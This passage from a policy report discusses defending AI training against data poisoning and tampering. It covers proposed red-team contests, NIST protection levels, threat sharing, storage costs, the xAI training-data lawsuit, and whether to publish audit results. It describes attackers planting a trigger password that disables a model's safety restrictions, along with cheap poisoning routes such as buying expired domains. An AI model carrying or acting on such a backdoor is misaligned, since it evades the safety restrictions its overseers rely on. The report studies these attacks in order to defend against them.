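2. The attackers try to plant a harmful behaviour that survives. They might start with a password that switches off a model's safety restrictions, because this is the easiest to create.
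3. If they fail, they get more help. They may insert large amounts of data at any stage, practise against the defences, or inspect the model halfway through training.
4. When an attack succeeds, the attackers stop changing it and the defenders try to improve.
5. If the defenders still can't win reliably, they get further safeguards in small steps, such as keeping their filters secret or recording where data came from.

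The last step could show which safeguards are worthwhile. A company has a strong reason to restrict who can see its filters if defenders win only when the filters are secret, but if secrecy makes no difference, it can publish them so that outsiders can look for mistakes. The contests would also measure how often defenders catch attackers who adapt. Because a win shows only that these attackers failed, the note's ideal result is defences that also work against attacks nobody used in developing them.

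### Exercises, standards and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise contests of this kind with real companies. They cite Eligible Receiver 97 as a precedent. In that classified 1997 exercise, NSA staff simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The defences proved inadequate, and the findings eventually led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

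Few people are expert in both breaking into networks and poisoning models, so the plan splits the work. Intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data and computers, while private security firms would start with a given level of access and try to corrupt a model. The private firms would work on copies of the training system, since an attack on a real training run could ruin it. One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, taking part could become compulsory for companies with large federal contracts, although Banerjee and Aarne present their proposals overall as free of regulatory burdens.

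They admit they don't know how to run such an exercise for pretraining. Planted web text has to survive all the later training before anyone can tell whether it worked, and a copy of a full pretraining run would be extremely expensive. The exercises would therefore be least informative about planting text on the web, the one route open to everybody.

Their second proposal is a set of voluntary NIST standards that cover both theft and tampering, with three levels of protection:

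| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 skilled people, or a disgruntled employee | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 people working for a year, as at many foreign intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000 people working for several years, for the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* defines an outside attacker without state backing in almost the same terms as level 1, with ten professionals and up to €1 million. Ranking attackers by budget makes sense for thieves, who have to break in, but less sense for people planting content, who can do so through a public web page or by taking a job with a vendor. A company could meet level 3 for its own network and still train on images from expired domains, which Carlini and colleagues found an attacker could buy for as little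 as $60.

The centre for sharing threat intelligence that Banerjee and Aarne propose would deal with some of these cheap attacks, because a company that found planted pages could warn the others. AI companies already have an information-sharing agreement through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but the government doesn't take part. Competitors who exchange information may break antitrust law, and the existing exemptions for cybersecurity do not clearly cover data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to establish an explicit exemption.

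### Cost and delay

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their security measures would make researchers less productive, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. A company that adopts the measures alone would lose productivity while its competitors would not. Banerjee and Aarne hope that research can make the measures easier to use and that government agencies will favour suppliers who meet the standards. Government buyers can influence companies that want public contracts, but they have little influence over a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

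Some measures require far more storage than others. Banerjee and Aarne elsewhere use the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text. The text would take up about 420 terabytes, which a company that can train such a model could easily store. But Banerjee and Aarne's ideal record of training also includes a snapshot of the model at every step. At two bytes per parameter, each snapshot would take up 10 terabytes, so 42 of them would need as much space as all the text, and a training run has many thousands of steps. They expect "major storage bottlenecks" and call for research into a more efficient method. The signed fingerprints that Liu and Sharma tested on much smaller models are one candidate.

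### Trade secrets

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the state's training data disclosure law. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. xAI also claims that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

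In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that this ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to the refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

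The EU tried to avoid this conflict by asking companies for less detail. A company doesn't have to reveal how it mixed its sources, and it reports the amount of text only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo's pretraining mix would fall into the same range as a dataset a thousandth of its size.

Trade secrecy is a serious objection to publishing training data, but a much weaker objection to having it checked, because a search for planted content can take place inside the company or under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already provides for outside evaluators of finished models to receive relevant training data where appropriate, if they agree to protect confidential information. The same arrangement could cover an audit of the data itself. A company that won't show the data even to an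 auditor bound by confidentiality could prove some facts about it cryptographically, though this would cost more.

### Teaching attackers

Detailed reports about filters and failed defences could help the next attacker. Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results of their exercises and share only anonymised lessons with the participating companies. Forethought suggests that companies keep some details of their audits secret if practising against those audits turns out to help attackers a lot.

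Classification has its own drawback, because customers couldn't find out which companies had failed. A developer whose filters missed most of the planted items would look the same as one whose filters caught them all, so it would be under less pressure to improve. A company could show the public how well a check performed without revealing how it works. It could publish the share of test items it caught, the general kinds of attack tested, the date, and who ran the test. The company and the auditor could keep the items themselves, the filter's code and its thresholds private.
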